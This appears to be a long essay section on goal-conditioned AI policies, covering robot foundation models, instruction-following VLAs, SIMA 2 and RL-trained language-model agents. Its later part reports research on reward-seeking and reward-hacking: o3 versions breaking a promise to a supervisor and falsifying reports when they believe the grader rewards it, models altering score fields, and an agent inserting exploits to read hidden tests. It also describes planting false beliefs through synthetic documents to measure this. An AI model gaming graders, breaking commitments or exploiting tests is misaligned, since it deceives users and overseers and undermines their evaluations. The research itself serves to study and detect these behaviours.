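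More elaborate tasks leave more room for error. In the shutter task, the humanoid was supposed to lift the shutter, get through on its feet and stand up. With one of the search methods that Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues used for comparison, it crawled through on its torso instead. The researchers watched the simulated attempts and rewrote any definitions that allowed unintended results. A user who supplies a reward to a physical robot would need a similar chance to check it.

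### A fixed objective for the length of a task

A system like Meta Motivo gives the user more control over what it pursues than a policy that accepts only goal states, and to that extent it fits Drexler's idea of a service better. The user can also include limits on side effects in the request, whereas the developers of a goal-state policy have to build those limits into training. These requested limits can cover only side effects that the user anticipates and B can represent.

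While z stays the same, however, the policy acts as a fixed-objective agent. Touati and Ollivier's theorem implies that, with perfect training, it would earn as much as an agent trained on that reward alone. A badly written reward would then cause the same kinds of problems as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the user can correct the reward in seconds, without retraining, provided someone notices the problem in time.

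The task vector also contains no instruction to stop. F counts future visits as if the same policy would stay in control indefinitely, so a pose or place prompt rewards time at the goal, as contrastive learning does. The policy therefore has the same incentive to protect its result as the robot that shut the gate in the passage. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, people pulled the humanoid to the ground while it was prompted to stand with outstretched arms. It got up and returned to the pose, which is useful unless the task is already over.

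Changing z replaces the user's reward completely, but some of the training objective is the same for every task. BFM-Zero's policy learns to maximise

F(s, a, z) · z + λ_D Q_D(s, a, z) + λ_R Q_R(s, a, z)

where Q_D measures resemblance to human movement, Q_R counts the penalties for unsafe movements, and the two λ factors set their weight. (The real policy and critics also receive a short history of observations.) A user can't switch off the last two terms with a prompt. The developers chose them openly, and a robot that protects its joints during every task is hardly pursuing a hidden agenda. But they can pull against a request, for instance when a user wants a movement that no human would make, and the policy then settles on a compromise between the user's reward and the developers'.

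## Robots and game-playing agents that take instructions in words

Writing a reward function is hard even for engineers, and most people would rather tell a robot to clean up the kitchen. An instruction-conditioned policy, π(a | o, ℓ), takes as input a sentence ℓ, which states the goal, and an observation o, which is usually camera images or a game screen.

Most current policies of this kind start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of text and images. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, treats Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, as the breakthrough for robotics. Google trained a vision-language model to output robot actions directly. Researchers call such a network a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

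### Copying demonstrations

The main training method is imitation. People steer a robot by remote control or play a game, and each stretch of the recording gets an instruction that describes it. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to raise

E_D[ log π_θ(a | o, ℓ) ]

Here E_D is the average over all recorded moments in the data set D, and a is the action the demonstrator took. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for a robot model, but with a short sequence of actions instead of a single action.

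Suppose a cup is on a counter, with a sink to the left and a shelf to the right. The instruction is "put the cup in the sink", and the demonstrator moves left. If the policy gave that move a probability of 0.5, this step contributes log 0.5, or −0.69, to the average. At a probability of 0.9 it contributes −0.11, and at 1 it contributes 0, the maximum.

The formula contains no reward, and no term in it depends on whether the cup ends up in the sink. If the demonstrator drops the cup, training also makes the policy more likely to repeat that clumsy movement.

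Leaving out the reward also has an advantage. The robot rewarded for time at its goal had an incentive to shut the gate in the passage, whereas an imitating policy mostly learns to shut gates where its demonstrators did. It also learns to carry a box around a glass of water if its demonstrators do, even though the glass isn't in any reward function.

DeepMind's XLand agents of 2021, by contrast, learned without human demonstrations, using reinforcement learning in a vast range of generated 3D worlds and multiplayer games. Their goals were logical formulas about objects in those worlds, such as "the agent is near a purple sphere" or "a yellow cube is on the floor". The simulator checked at every step whether the formula was true and used the result as the reward. According to *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), the agents became competent across a separate set of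 test tasks and failed completely only on a few that humans could not do either. But a user could ask only for things that the formulas could express.

Reinforcement learning also works with goals in words. In *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model look at a simple version of the game Craftax and write a list of goals in order of priority. A policy received this list, encoded as numbers, and was trained with PPO. The policy had the highest success rate of the methods they compared on 15 of the game's 22 achievements, and the second highest on the other seven. Imitation remains the usual starting point in robotics because a physical robot cannot make millions of attempts quickly and safely, as an agent in a game can.

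### SIMA 2, an agent for video games

Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2 in November 2025. It plays 3D video games from the screen image, using a virtual keyboard and mouse, and can talk to the user as it plays. The SIMA Team built it from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's language model (*SIMA 2*, 2025). On its own, Flash-Lite succeeded on only 3.2% of the team's automatically scored tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, so the agent needed training data on how to act.

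Most of the data came from human players. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards. This resembles hindsight relabelling, since the player states the goal after the result is known, and the description may not match what the player was trying to do. In other recordings, one person watched the game and gave instructions while another controlled the character, which avoided this problem.

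Gemini Pro then added written reasoning and dialogue to a small number of good recordings. Some of these examples continued after the task ended and showed the agent doing nothing, so that it would learn to keep still when it had finished. SIMA 2 therefore learned at least part of its termination condition, unlike the goal-state policies. Some tests limited how many actions it could take after completing a task.

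The final stage of SIMA 2's training used reinforcement learning. Each task had a starting point in a game, an instruction and a program that checked for success. Human participants suggested most tasks, and the researchers removed any that a person could not finish within a time limit. The full training objective therefore rewards outcomes, unlike the imitation formula.

The player gives SIMA 2 an instruction, and SIMA 2 can work out simple steps by itself. For harder requests, the researchers added Gemini Pro as a planner. It periodically reviews the recent video, writes a summary for its own later use, and gives SIMA 2 the next short instruction. In one example, the two models built a campfire from a diagram.

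#### How the researchers scored it

In research environments, a program can check the game's state to see whether the agent has completed a task, such as lifting a cube. Commercial games rarely expose that information, so the researchers wrote programs that detect on-screen text, such as a message that the player has collected an item. For tasks that neither method could judge, five people watched each video, because individual raters sometimes disagreed.

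SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its 2024 predecessor, SIMA 1, on new tasks in familiar games. It came close to human players but remained weaker at combat and gathering resources.

The researchers also tested SIMA 2 on ASKA, a Viking survival game, and on 50 Minecraft tasks from the MineDojo benchmark. They had left both games out of its game training. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1's in both. In Minecraft, it completed at least some attempts at 26 of the 50 tasks, compared with two for SIMA 1. The original Gemini model's training data included a great deal of text about Minecraft, which probably helped, but it probably included less about ASKA, which was a recent game.

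People new to both games succeeded on their first attempts at about 32% of selected ASKA tasks and 19% of selected Minecraft tasks. The researchers conclude that SIMA 2 is approaching this level but warn against direct comparison. The people more often ran out of time, while the agent more often explored badly.

SIMA 2 could also follow instructions unlike those in its game recordings. When a user asked it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it went to the red one. It followed instructions in French, German and Chinese, although all its game training was in English, and it chopped down a tree when given an axe emoji and a tree emoji. These are individual examples, reported without success rates.

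The researchers then let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without human players. A Gemini model scored each attempt from video on a scale of 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. After several rounds of training on a fixed set of tasks, the agent scored above 50 on all of them. Gemini can also generate the tasks, so that one program supplies the goals, another pursues them and a third scores the results.

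#### A newer way to play Minecraft

More recent agents can play a game without copying human keystrokes. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four general-purpose coding agents the single instruction to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents controlled their characters by writing programs with an existing library for Minecraft bots. They divided the work among themselves, wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon after a little over 27 hours.

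This was a single run on the Easy setting. Nobody broke the goal into steps for the agents. The researchers could stop the run at any time but never needed to intervene. The goal also had a clear end, since the game determines whether the dragon is dead.

### π0.7, a robot model

In April 2026, the robotics company Physical Intelligence published π0.7, a network with about 5 billion parameters. Most of them belong to a vision-language model, and a smaller part outputs the robot's next 50 movements. On most of the company's robots, these take one second, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before the network produces a new set.

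A language instruction is only part of the prompt. It can also include:

- the current step, such as "open the fridge door"
- pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later
- labels for the speed and quality of the work, and for whether it contains mistakes

Ai and colleagues wanted to train on all the recordings they had, including failures, but a policy that imitates them all equally learns to perform badly some of the time. Human annotators therefore graded recordings from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes. The network learned what work of each grade looks like, and in use the prompt always specifies quality 5 with no mistakes.

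A grade of this kind partly serves the purpose of a reward, but the policy receives it as an input and training does not maximise it. When versions of π0.7 were trained to fold laundry, adding lower-quality recordings improved the version trained with labels and could worsen the version trained without labels.

Rewards also influence π0.7 indirectly, because some of the recordings it learned from came from earlier robots that had used reinforcement learning to master a single task. By imitating those robots, π0.7 matched their performance at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes.

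#### From an instruction to a movement

The user gives an overall instruction. A second network with the same basic design as the policy breaks it into steps, or a human coach gives the steps aloud. An image generator can then draw what the cameras should see when the current step is done. It updates the image when the step changes or after four seconds. The policy produces movements to match the step and any image.

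Each program in this chain receives a goal from the one before it. This fits Drexler's definition of a service, in which the client can be another program. The user sees only the first goal and the last movement.

Many of the training pictures are later frames from the same recording, so the policy learns from goals that the demonstrator reached. The researchers add pictures to only a quarter of the training examples. With a picture, the network mainly has to learn which movements lead from one image to the other, and it does this much faster than it learns from words.

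#### New rooms, tasks and robots

For their broadest test of following instructions, the researchers took robots to four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, they gave the robot three to six instructions, such as to tidy objects or clean up a spill, and counted how many it carried out correctly. π0.7 did much better than the company's two previous models.

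Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data, and are between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot. In one test, a large two-armed robot succeeded at folding shirts 80% of the time, although all the folding data came from other, lighter robots. Ten experienced human operators, also new to folding shirts with that robot, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control.

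The researchers caution that the data set is so large and varied that they cannot always tell whether a task is truly new.

The robot still needed help with long, unfamiliar tasks. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer from a single request, but it could when a human coach gave it one step at a time, such as picking up the potato or opening the air fryer. The researchers then used the coach's instructions to train the network that chooses the steps. On five tasks, the robot performed about as well with this network as with the live coach, and nobody had to record any new movements.

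In October 2026, Physical Intelligence offered outside developers access to its latest models (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The developers upload recordings from their own robots, adapt a model to their task and run it on the company's servers. Many workplaces therefore still need to adapt a model to the task as well as give it instructions.

Google DeepMind released a newer robot model on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), reports tests on more than 200 tasks. Success at taking down a hanging mug and placing it on a table rose from 29% to 75%, and success at closing a toolbox rose from 0% to 93%. On a Mercedes-Benz production line, the model succeeded 96% of the time. These success rates do not show whether a robot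 would have done something else if given a different instruction.

### Does the instruction change what the robot does?

Researchers can test whether a robot follows its instructions by changing the instruction and keeping the scene the same. Many such tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Recent models score about 97–99% on LIBERO, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey.

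*When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes four groups of tasks in LIBERO. The Spatial tasks vary the positions of the objects, and the Object tasks vary which objects are present. The Goal tasks keep both the same and change only what the robot has to do. The Long tasks vary all of these and take several stages.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used model, with blank instructions. The model did about as well as before on the Object tasks, and its performance dropped markedly only on the Long tasks. The paper concludes that in practice the model behaves more like one that takes no language at all.

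*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about memorisation, partly by moving objects. Two models that had scored above 90% scored 0% when the objects were moved slightly from their training positions. This shows that the models had memorised movements, but not whether they understood their instructions, since a robot could understand its instruction perfectly and still reach for the wrong place.

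*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, with and without an add-on the paper calls residual affordance steering. The researchers replaced every instruction with a phrase that had no useful content, such as "do something".

| Tasks | Success of π0 with an empty phrase | Success with the add-on |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 29.2% | 79.0% |
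| Object | 43.4% | 96.2% |
| Goal | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Long | 30.2% | 69.4% |

With the add-on, the robot completed nearly all the Object tasks without being told what they were, so their scenes must contain almost everything a policy needs to identify the task. Success stayed close to zero on the Goal tasks, where the scenes lack this information.

The results for π0 alone are harder to interpret. Its success on the Object tasks more than halved, although the scene provided enough information. A phrase may disrupt a network just by being unfamiliar, so a fall in performance does not prove that the network understood the original words.

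A clearer test is to instruct the robot to do a different task that is possible in the same scene. If the policy uses the words, the robot should switch tasks. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) ran this test on OpenVLA-OFT, as part of a study of 21,350 episodes. The policy followed the new instruction in the Goal tasks, where ten goals share one scene, but ignored it and acted on the layout when the layout predicted the task.

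This makes the blank-instruction result look too general. If ten tasks begin from the same scene, a policy without an instruction has to guess which task to do, so its performance on the Goal tasks should collapse. The same model can use language or ignore it, depending on the tasks it trained on. The public versions of OpenVLA-OFT in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) include one for each group of tasks, so a version trained on a single group may have learned its tasks without relying on the instructions.

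Success on reworded instructions does not show that a policy uses them, because a policy that ignores language does equally well with any wording if the scene makes the task obvious. *LangGap* (2026) notes that changing the language in LIBERO-Plus lowered success by about 25%, which is relatively little. Changing the camera angle or the arm's starting position cut success from about 95% to under 30%. The small effect of language could mean that the models interpret paraphrases correctly or that they mostly ignore the words.

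*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that models rank differently on different tests. The model with the highest average on LIBERO-Plus (85%) came fourth on a separate set of paraphrased instructions. Even the two language tests ranked the models differently, so a single score for "language robustness" depends heavily on how the researchers changed the wording.

### Why training can leave the words unused

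The imitation formula explains these results. Suppose the demonstrators in the cup example sometimes take the cup to the sink and sometimes to the shelf, always as instructed. A policy that uses the instruction can predict the first move perfectly, which makes the average in the formula 0, while a policy that ignores the instruction can only match how often each move occurs.

| Share of recordings that go to the sink | Best average without the instruction | Advantage of using it |
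|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 98% | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

If the robot goes to the sink in every recording at this counter, the instruction adds no information about what to do, and training does not favour a policy that uses it. The robot may then go to the sink even when asked to put the cup on the shelf. The advantage in the last column is the conditional mutual information between action and instruction given the scene, which measures how much the instruction reduces uncertainty about the next action once the scene is known.

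Even when the recordings are evenly split, the advantage of using the instruction is easy to miss. Once the arm has started moving left, its position shows where it is going, and the policy can predict the remaining movements without the instruction. If a recording has 300 moments and the instruction matters at only one of them, using it improves the average by only about 0.002 (0.69/300), even though a robot that ignores it goes to the wrong place half the time.

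Starting from a model that already understands language does not remove the problem, because training must still connect words to movements. Real data sets may contain few examples that teach this connection. *LangGap* cites an audit of robot training data in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

A direct remedy is to record several different tasks in the same scene, as in LIBERO's Goal tasks. Ai and colleagues tested whether their more detailed prompts also helped. In their training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so the researchers asked for the reverse. Earlier models struggled to follow the reversed instruction, while π0.7 did much better.

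π0.7 also had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the recordings showed only the reverse. It needed the generated pictures to succeed at this task. The image generator had learned from far more varied data than the robot policy had, and a picture of food in the fridge was harder for the policy to confuse with its usual task.

### Broader requests and less exact tests

Users can ask in words for things that nobody defined in advance. In one test, π0.7 had to pick up the object that a person would use to eat soup. To specify this task with a goal state, the user would have to know which object that is and where it should end up. With the forward-backward methods, the user would need a reward for it.

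People also leave much of what they want unsaid. Someone who asks for the kitchen to be cleaned up normally doesn't want the plates thrown away, and a listener can infer this from context. Pretraining on human text and training on human demonstrations give a policy some basis for making the same inference. SIMA 2 can also ask a question when a request is ambiguous, which a policy π(a | s, g) cannot do if its only outputs are movements.

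Giving an agent instructions in words does not guarantee that it will interpret them sensibly. In the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, robots following such instructions violated safety conditions in many of their successful runs. A policy that has learned to ignore an instruction also cannot act on what the speaker meant by it.

A designer who states goals in words gives up an exact test of success. A program can check whether a box is within 7 cm of its target or whether an XLand formula is true, and can relabel a failed attempt just as easily, but no short program can check whether a kitchen is clean. A person has to judge the result, or the designer has to rely on an indirect sign of success, such as a message on a game screen.

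A model can score a wider range of tasks, but less precisely. The SIMA Team adjusted Gemini's scoring instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. The score reflects both whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. An agent that completes the task after a long detour could therefore score about the same as one that takes a direct route but stops just short, and training would treat them as about equally good.

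## Language-model agents trained on many tasks

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and writes an output, such as an answer, a program or a series of commands to a computer. Developers call a model an agent when it works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. They train one network on many kinds of task, each with a grader, which is the program, model or person that scores the output. The grader serves the same purpose as the 7 cm distance test for the robot arm, but it scores code, mathematics or conversation.

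### The prompt as a supplied goal

Write x for the prompt, y for the output and r(x, y) for the grader's score. Training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = E_{x∼D} [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) ]

D is the set of training prompts. The starting model, π₀, has already learned to write from large amounts of text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities differ from the starting model's, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

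Without the penalty, this is the goal-conditioned objective from the corridor example, with prompts in place of goals, D in place of p(g), and the score in place of the return. A prompt usually contains the starting state as well as the goal, so it corresponds to the pair (s, g) written as one text. For example, a request to fix a bug comes with the faulty code.

The penalty applies to every task, and no prompt can switch it off. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and the grader scores one of them 1 and the other 0. The best policy chooses each answer with probability proportional to π₀(y | x) e^(r/β). It gives the better answer 88% of the time at β = 0.5 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1. Answers with equal scores keep their relative frequencies from the starting model, so if both answers scored 1, they would stay equally common.

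OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) made this kind of training well known. People compared pairs of answers, a second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as r. Developers have since added automatic graders that check answers, mainly to improve math and coding, as *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes. Researchers call training with these graders reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

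*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes a small experiment of the current type. At each of 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts. The experiment used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each attempt's score with the average for the same prompt. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below, before rescaling. Training then makes the passes more likely and the failures less likely. If all 16 pass, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

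Only the scores enter this calculation. Two attempts that pass for different reasons get exactly the same encouragement.

### Two policies that earn the same score

A policy could do what the prompt asks, or it could use the prompt to predict what the grader will reward and do that. Both kinds of policy write the same outputs as long as the grader rewards exactly what the prompt asks for.

An agent might be given a function that returns the number of days in a month but always gives 28 for February. The prompt is "make this function handle leap years", and the code must pass all of the grader's tests. If the tests are right, both policies write the correct function and score 1. But one test might mistakenly expect 29 days in February 2100, which will not be a leap year.

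| Tests | Policy that follows the prompt | Policy that follows the grader |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Correct function, score 1 | Correct function, score 1 |
| One expects 29 days in February 2100 | Correct function and a note about the bad test, score 0 | Function that is wrong for 2100, score 1 |

If 2% of the training tasks have a mistake like this, the first policy averages 0.98 and the second averages 1. The second policy therefore has an advantage when some graders are inaccurate, but neither has one when all the graders are accurate.

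The two policies have the same training objective and the same supplied goal, and differ only in the goal that their weights encode. The second policy has a persistent goal of getting a good grade, whatever the instruction. It is still as goal-conditioned as the first under the formal definition, because it takes the prompt as an input and responds to every change in it.

The corridor agent that walked towards a lamp had a similar fault. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 ways of training agents on one task after another. They found that salient features, which would include a lamp, influence what agents do in unfamiliar environments. A designer can correct the corridor agent by hanging the lamp over the wrong cell in some training episodes. Adding such cases works less well against a policy that follows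 the grader, because each added task has its own grader, and a policy that correctly predicts what that grader rewards still gets full marks.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second policy's behaviour reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4.

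Their definition concerns how a model's behaviour changes when information about the grader changes. It leaves open whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding further changes to its weights. It can also apply if, as Drexler holds, models don't want anything.

People often confuse reward-seeking with reward-hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. A well-known boat-racing agent that went in circles to collect points was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a grader. A coding model is reward-seeking without reward-hacking if it considers faking its test results, works out that a grader would probably catch this, and then writes honest code that looks exactly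 as the user hoped.

Performance scores can also fail to reveal reward hacking. In the four test environments of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models learned shortcuts such as overstating the correctness of their answers or altering a score field they could access. Sometimes the ordinary performance score held steady or rose while the shortcut became more common.

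### Teaching a model false beliefs about its grader

To tell the two policies apart, a researcher has to change what the grader rewards without changing what the user wants. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt, as in the odd-number example, is unreliable because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. When researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a choice between code the grader would prefer and code users would prefer, it treated the choice as a test and submitted the code users would prefer.

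*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way round this. The researchers continued a model's training on documents about a fictional world so that the model learned the false information in them. The documents included academic papers, news articles, company memos and textbooks. One was the script of a programming video, which claimed that solutions with a certain style pass 96% of code-quality checks.

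The styles were matters of taste. Python code can build a list with a list comprehension, which is one compact line, or with a longer loop. It can use single or double quotation marks, and it can handle errors gracefully or stop as soon as one occurs. The documents described what the grader and other parties preferred. The researchers checked that the documents did not describe AI models acting on those preferences, because a model might have imitated that behavior.

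A model taught only the false belief that the grader likes list comprehensions may start writing them because it infers that users like them too. The researchers saw this happen in early experiments, so they taught each model two opposing beliefs, for example that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. They taught a second copy of the model the reverse.

#### The gap between two copies

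Let f be a style, such as comprehensions, and R the share of a copy's programs that use it. The measure is

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and zero for one that ignores both, however often it uses comprehensions.

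Raw percentages make it hard to compare a rare style with a common one, because a copy that already uses a style 90% of the time can rise by at most 10 points. For their main results, Højmark and colleagues therefore used the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a rate R are log(R / (1 − R)). On this measure, the move from 30% to 80% is 2.2 and a move from 90% to 99% is 2.4.

To test the method first on models with known loyalties, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model, which already favoured the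 grader, and partly to weak training. Even so, a negative result for a particular model should be interpreted cautiously.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two other models to reward-hack. The average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, which had learned to hack less thoroughly.

#### Four stages of o3

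The main experiment used four versions of o3, saved at different points in one capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. For each version, the researchers trained 36 copies, one for every combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law that the model had little reason to care about. All the copies then worked on 14 sets of coding tasks.

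The later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, whichever party it was in conflict with. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and the EU law, so the model had not simply become more responsive to new documents about authorities in general.

Højmark and colleagues estimated a probability of 1.000 that the average gap had grown between the first and last versions, for every pairing with the grader. That estimate accounts only for sampling error within this one run, and another run might have gone differently. The trend was strong on the short Python tasks but smaller and sometimes uncertain on a set of realistic programming exercises and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma.

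#### A promise to a supervisor

Because the choice of quotation marks matters little, the researchers repeated the test with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who demand honesty. The other set reversed these roles. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete its coding task.

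| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Believing that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, but believing that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty had little effect when the grader rewarded something else. In one transcript, the model recalled that leadership treated a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the tests would decide its grade, made the promise and then used the tool.

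In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The result was similar, with the model's beliefs about the grader making a small difference early in training and a large one later.

#### How far the result reaches

Højmark and colleagues examined whether the late version has a larger gap because it absorbs documents better, or because it reasons for longer and so has more chances to recall them. They concluded that neither explains the trend. The much smaller change between the other parties is also evidence against better absorption. The researchers could not rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party. On some tasks the models seldom recalled what they had learned, which may have hidden part of the effect.

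The researchers limit their claim to the kinds of task they tested, because a model might reason about graders when it writes code and about the user when it chats. The tested versions had no safety training. Such training could reduce reward-seeking, or it could just teach a model which behaviour scores well on safety tests, and the test scores would look the same in both cases.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the result during a training course on AI safety. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR, and the effect did not appear. A course project could miss a modest effect. The result still makes it less likely that RLVR always produces a strong one.

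### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

The o3 experiment shows that a tendency grew but doesn't explain why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes quantitatively which pressures in training make a trait more common. A trait is a feature that an output has or lacks, such as reasoning about the grader. The researchers verified the framework empirically across different models and training set-ups.

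A related equation shows how selection of this kind works. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found that the spread of traits in reinforcement learning follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In models trained with GRPO, its estimates closely matched the changes they measured. Suppose each training step changes an output's probability in proportion to how far its score is above or below average. The share p of outputs with a trait then changes by

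Δp = η p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the average score of outputs with the trait, r₀ is the average score of the others, and η is the size of the step.

Suppose 10% of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader. These attempts pass 80% of the time and the others 50%. With η = 1, one step raises the share of attempts with such reasoning from 10% to 10% + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 12.7%. The reasoning need not have caused the higher pass rate. It may just be more common in long, careful attempts and spread along with them. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

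A small advantage accumulates over many steps. In the leap-year example, faulty tests in 2% of tasks gave the policy that followed the grader an average lead of 0.02. If that lead stays constant and nothing else interferes, a trait that starts in 10% of outputs reaches 90% after about 220 steps.

#### Practice that carries over

*Physics of RL*, an online post, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. One possible reason is that a fixed amount of training is divided among more tasks. A trick that works in only one task, such as a memorised format for its answers, improves only when that task comes up, while a general strategy also improves through training on other tasks. Suppose training has 1,000 steps, and each step on another task improves the general strategy half as much as a step on the task itself.

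| Number of tasks | Practice for a trick in its own task | Practice for a general strategy in the same task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 steps | 200 + ½ × 800 = 600 steps |
| 100 | 10 steps | 10 + ½ × 990 = 505 steps |

An agent practices the general strategy three times as much as the trick when it trains on five tasks, and about fifty times as much when it trains on a hundred. With more tasks, the general strategy is therefore more likely to earn the higher score.

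The post's own argument relies on a simulated toy model in which each attempt either includes reward-seeking reasoning or doesn't. Skill at each approach grows with use and partly carries over to other environments. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for training to make it dominant. Training runs until nothing changes, so the result does not depend on a fixed budget like the 1,000 steps above.

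The toy model further depends on the assumptions that reasoning about the grader improves scores on average and that it carries over at least as well as direct skill at the tasks does. Another assumption, which the post itself calls unrealistic, is that getting better at a task directly does not help the reward-seeking approach. One commenter argues that reward-seeking would not be worth learning if it depended entirely on those direct skills.

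#### Other strategies that generalise

Reading the prompt carefully and doing what it asks is also a strategy that works across environments, as is arithmetic, according to another comment on the post. Training on more varied environments gives all of these an advantage over tricks that work in only a few, but it does not by itself favour reward-seeking over following instructions. Which of the two training favours depends on how common each is in the starting model, how quickly each improves, and how often the grader rewards something other than what the prompt asks for.

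Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would all do equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that a normally unwanted behaviour is acceptable in that task. Following the prompt then conflicts less often with scoring well with the grader.

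Training on varied tasks therefore has a mixed record as a remedy. It rewards robots for using their instructions, and language-model agents train on so many tasks that they cannot do well without reading the prompt. But a policy can also read the prompt closely to work out how someone will grade its answer.

### Do agents do what the prompt asks?

A model can also pursue the goal it is given by means that nobody wanted. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the testing organisation METR, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent set-up.

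Such cases occur alongside a great deal of ordinary compliance. The four coding agents that beat Minecraft, for example, never needed an intervention. Højmark and colleagues designed tests to bring out reward-seeking, and even in those, the two o3 versions they examined aimed their final action at the grader in only 39–42% of transcripts. They also cite a check by Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Grader awareness does not imply reward-seeking, since a model can think about its grader and still do what the user asked.

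A model's compliance with instructions is poor evidence of which policy it has learned. For most tasks, the prompt is the best available guide to what will be rewarded, so a reward-seeker would also follow instructions nearly all the time. Cases where instructions and the grading criteria conflict provide better evidence, but results from the late versions of o3 and the Olmo 3 models support different conclusions.

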